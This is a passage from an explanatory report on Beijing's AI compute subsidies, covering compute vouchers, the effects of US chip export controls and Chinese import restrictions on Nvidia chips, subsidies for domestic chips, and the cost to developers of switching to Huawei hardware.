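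Beijing's vouchers should have a weaker effect on prices, because only about 100 firms have received them and many suppliers also sell to customers in other cities. A subsidised firm is more likely to outbid an unsubsidised one than to raise prices for everyone. City officials may accept this if the outbid firm is in Shanghai, but less readily if it is a Haidian start-up whose compute bill was too small for the 2025 round. The Bureau's requirement that prices match the market stops a supplier from overcharging one subsidised customer, but it can't prevent the market price from rising.

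The 15 per cent saving is about what one would expect from subtracting the refunds from the bills, since the scheme refunds up to 20 per cent and limits the largest claims. To show how much customers really gained, the Bureau would also need to estimate what suppliers would have charged without the vouchers.

Supporters of vouchers can reply that supply can soon grow. Vouchers let customers rent more computing power, which can help a company convince lenders that a new centre will have enough customers. Vouchers can also bring users to centres with idle chips without raising the price. Beijing's capacity has grown while the vouchers have been available, but the city was also supporting construction directly, so this growth can't be credited to the vouchers.

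The reply is right in principle, but the Bureau's scheme offers builders little assurance. Chips and buildings take years to pay for, while the 2026 round covers less than seven months of compute. The maximum refund for large training customers also fell by five-sixths from 2025 to 2026, which would have disrupted the plans of a centre relying on those customers. A subsidy with terms fixed for several years would give lenders more to rely on.

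The city can also pay for capacity directly. At the July 2026 press conference, it offered up to 30 million yuan for projects that included qualifying compute deployments, according to 华尔街见闻's *算力部署、软件智能技改、“模型首方案” ……北京最高补贴3000万*. This funding is more likely than a voucher to add compute, provided the builders can buy chips.

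## How have US chip export controls changed Beijing's plans?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and since 2025 China's central government has also discouraged or blocked some purchases of American chips. Both sets of rules affect which chips Beijing's computing centres can install and which rentals the city will subsidise.

### What the United States allows

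The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence, which it had little hope of getting. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 the US government blocked these chips too by focusing the rules on computing speed. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, whose peak speed is less than a sixth of the H100's.

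The US government barred exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Qian (2025), in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. It later relaxed the rules on a much faster chip, the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Donald Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. In January 2026 US officials began considering applications individually, and they approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

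Few of the licensed chips arrived at first. US records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. Deliveries then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

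On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The US still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but the US has now restricted this too. A new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security targets "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately on 16 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the date as 19 November,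 when the government formally published the rule.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. At 16-bit precision, the limit is 750 P, or about 760 H200s, which is slightly more than the capacity of the 700 P centre in Mentougou. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

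A small Beijing company could still rent chips abroad, as long as the data centre's Chinese customers together stay below the limit. A company that trains frontier models would find this much harder. Alibaba has said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If large developers bring their training back to China, they will compete with Beijing's smaller firms for the chips there.

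### What the central government allows

The central government began discouraging use of the H20 soon after the US allowed its sale to China again. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let outsiders control them. Officials also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

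A stricter rule followed that autumn for data centres built with public money. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that new projects with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would judge more advanced projects individually. The sources did not know whether the rule applied nationwide. The central government has not published the text, so it is unclear how strictly Beijing's centres must follow it.

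Private companies have had somewhat more freedom. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. Several large internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

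But the central government has not approved imports on a large scale, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two unnamed people. In theory, those chips could supply more than 590,000 P, seven times Beijing's total in mid-2026. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 chips at last year's prices. Nvidia may have sold others earlier or not yet recorded the sales, or the estimate may be too high. Even a quarter of the reported stock would have more computing power than the whole city had in June.

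### Why the city built its own supply

The US tightening of chip export rules in October 2023 cannot have prompted the large public centre in Haidian, although the South China Morning Post connected it to the centre's opening that December. Builders had started work in September, and the city had promised AI companies more compute in May. The original 2022 controls could have influenced the decision to build, but the operator also had a simpler reason, because universities and small companies were short of compute.

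Tencent's failure to get the chips it wanted in 2025 is also weak evidence about the effect of the US controls alone, because the US and Chinese governments both restricted or discouraged purchases of the H20 that year. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, but it buys from the same suppliers as Beijing's developers.

Controls can also limit the supply of Chinese chips. US sanctions prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from freely buying the equipment it needs to make advanced chips. A city that switches from Nvidia to Huawei chips may therefore still have to wait for them.

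### The subsidy for domestic chips

The Bureau's April 2024 infrastructure plan promised money to companies that buy domestic graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, to provide computing services. The subsidy goes to these companies rather than their customers, and it depends on how much each company invests. The plan does not give the rate, as the South China Morning Post noted.

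Such a subsidy can make a slower chip worth buying. Suppose a Chinese chip does 60 per cent as much useful work as an Nvidia chip and costs 70 per cent as much. A buyer gets 14 per cent less work for each yuan, and a subsidy of about 15 per cent of the purchase price would close the gap. The buyer would still have to pay to adapt software, and would need more chips, space and electricity to do the same work.

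If the central government's rule for state-funded data centres applies in Beijing, a company that accepts the city's money to buy Huawei chips could no longer put Nvidia chips in the same project. The same would presumably apply to owners who take public money to convert an old data centre under the Bureau's data centre scheme.

### What the city wants by 2027

The 2024–2027 plan also calls for Beijing to be able to build, by 2027, intelligent computing centres that are fully "independent and controllable", the Chinese policy phrase for technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. English summaries often get this target wrong. China Policy describes it as "100 percent domestic AI infrastructure", and the South China Morning Post as "self-sufficiency".

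The target concerns what the city can build, so Beijing could meet it with one large centre made entirely from domestic technology while other centres kept using Nvidia chips. It would not have to replace the thousands of foreign chips that private clouds may already have. The Mentougou centre, which the city calls fully domestic, suggests that Beijing can already build such a centre on a small scale.

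If "independent and controllable" is read strictly to include the machines that make the chips, a Huawei chip made with foreign equipment would not qualify, because the US has shown that it can restrict that equipment. The city appears to be using a looser definition, based on who designed the chip and its software.

The central government may set a target for actual use of domestic technology. In June 2026 it was drafting a five-year plan, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of AI data centres with 80 per cent domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). That would be a much clearer commitment to buy Chinese products than Beijing's 2027 target, although it would allow some foreign technology.

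### Can companies use vouchers for Nvidia chips?

The city's compute vouchers have never been limited to domestic chips, but the Bureau's 2026 voucher guide excludes compute equipment that "relevant national departments" have clearly declared a security risk or advised against using. The guide does not name any company or chip.

The H20 probably falls under this clause, but this is an inference. The internet regulator summoned Nvidia for an explanation but did not announce that it had found a fault, so the summons alone does not seem to be a clear declaration of risk. The notices Bloomberg described come closer, because they advised companies against using the chip. But the central government did not publish them, and their strongest advice concerned government work. A start-up could reasonably argue that no official had clearly told it to avoid the H20.

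The case for excluding the H200 is weaker, since officials have let some companies buy it for training. It is less clear whether the H100 and A100 are excluded. US rules stop Nvidia from selling them to China, but the clause is about warnings from Chinese authorities and does not mention foreign export law. A supplier that bought A100s before October 2022 may therefore be able to rent them to a customer with a voucher.

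The Bureau relies partly on suppliers to judge whether the compute they rent out is compliant, and they must certify this with a company seal. The usage report form for applicants has no field for the chip model, though the contract and delivery records may include it. A cautious supplier may prefer to offer domestic chips to customers who plan to claim support, even if Nvidia chips would qualify. If the Bureau published a list of excluded chips, suppliers would know which ones to avoid.

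Another city scheme favours Chinese technology more openly. The science and technology commission's vouchers, introduced in September 2026, encourage small firms to use domestic chips and software, though these firms may find it hardest to switch.

### What it costs to switch

Developers usually write a model in a general programming framework such as PyTorch, which runs each calculation through a small program written for a particular chip. Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, its collection of these programs and related tools. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. If CANN has no program for a calculation the model needs, or only a slow one, developers have to write one themselves.

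After moving a model from Nvidia to Huawei chips, engineers must check that it learns as well as before. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and small errors can build up over weeks of training. The engineers also have to adjust how the chips exchange results, since a method that suits Nvidia's network may leave Huawei's chips idle. Moving later to Cambricon or Moore Threads, two other Chinese chip companies, means repeating much of this work because each has its own software.

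Adapting software is a heavier burden for a small company. If two engineers, each costing 50,000 yuan a month, need three months to adapt a start-up's software, the work costs 300,000 yuan. That is more than the 200,000 yuan that a start-up with a 2 million yuan compute bill could claim for registering a new model. For a company that spends 100 million yuan on compute, adaptation costing ten times as much, or 3 million yuan, would equal only 3 per cent of that spending.

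Large developers have had trouble too. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, the Financial Times reported that August. After repeated technical problems, it used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The central government made the same distinction in 2026, when it allowed an exception for training in its policy on Nvidia's H200. The exception is good evidence that switching is still difficult, because officials who are trying to reduce dependence on Nvidia have little reason to exaggerate its advantages.

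Large models can be trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, reaching 30 per cent of the cluster's theoretical speed. At 30 per cent, the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 23 days on 10,000 P, compared with 17 days at 40 per cent.

The chips probably account for only part of this gap. Huawei's model was a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token and is harder to run efficiently on any chip. With a simpler design, Huawei's team reached about half the theoretical speed on more than 8,000 Ascend chips. But Huawei knows its own hardware better than any customer, so a start-up renting the same chips would probably get worse results.

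Beijing hopes to make up for slower chips partly by linking more of them. Its plan for 2026–2030 aims for clusters of 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size made from Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a theoretical speed of about 75,000 P, nearly as much as the whole city had in mid-2026. It would also use a great deal of electricity. The Beijing Municipal Government wants to raise the number of tokens generated per kilowatt-hour from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030, which will be difficult if the city has to rely on inefficient chips.

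### Would Beijing have subsidised compute anyway?

Beijing would probably have offered something like its vouchers even without US controls. Small companies complained about the cost of compute from the start, and the vouchers help with that cost whoever made the chips. Governments that can buy Nvidia chips also subsidise compute. India, for example, covers up to 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users under its national AI programme. But high prices in Beijing are partly linked to the controls, since scarcity makes chips more expensive. The city's first promises also came after the October 2022 controls, so their timing does not show whether Beijing would have acted without them.

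Without the threat of being cut off, Beijing would have been much less likely to pay companies to buy domestic chips or to set its 2027 target. Chinese chipmakers have gained a more secure market as a result. Nvidia said in 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero, though it had reason to stress its losses because it was lobbying the US government to relax the controls. Its sales have since partly recovered.

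The US controls alone did not guarantee a market for Chinese chips, because Nvidia kept designing chips that met the rules and Chinese companies kept buying them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have recently ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the US allows, worth over $35 billion at list price. The strongest guarantee of demand for Chinese chips is the central government's rule on state-funded data centres. Reuters found that AI data centres had attracted over $100 billion in state funding since 2021, so even a rule limited to new projects could bring Chinese chipmakers a lot of business.

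The controls have also contributed to a shortage that vouchers cannot fix. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. If rents rose in proportion, a company that got 20 per cent of its bill back would still pay 2.4 times as much as before. But the central government caused part of the shortage in 2026 by holding back chips that the US had allowed Nvidia to sell. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would help Beijing's developers more than any voucher the city has offered.
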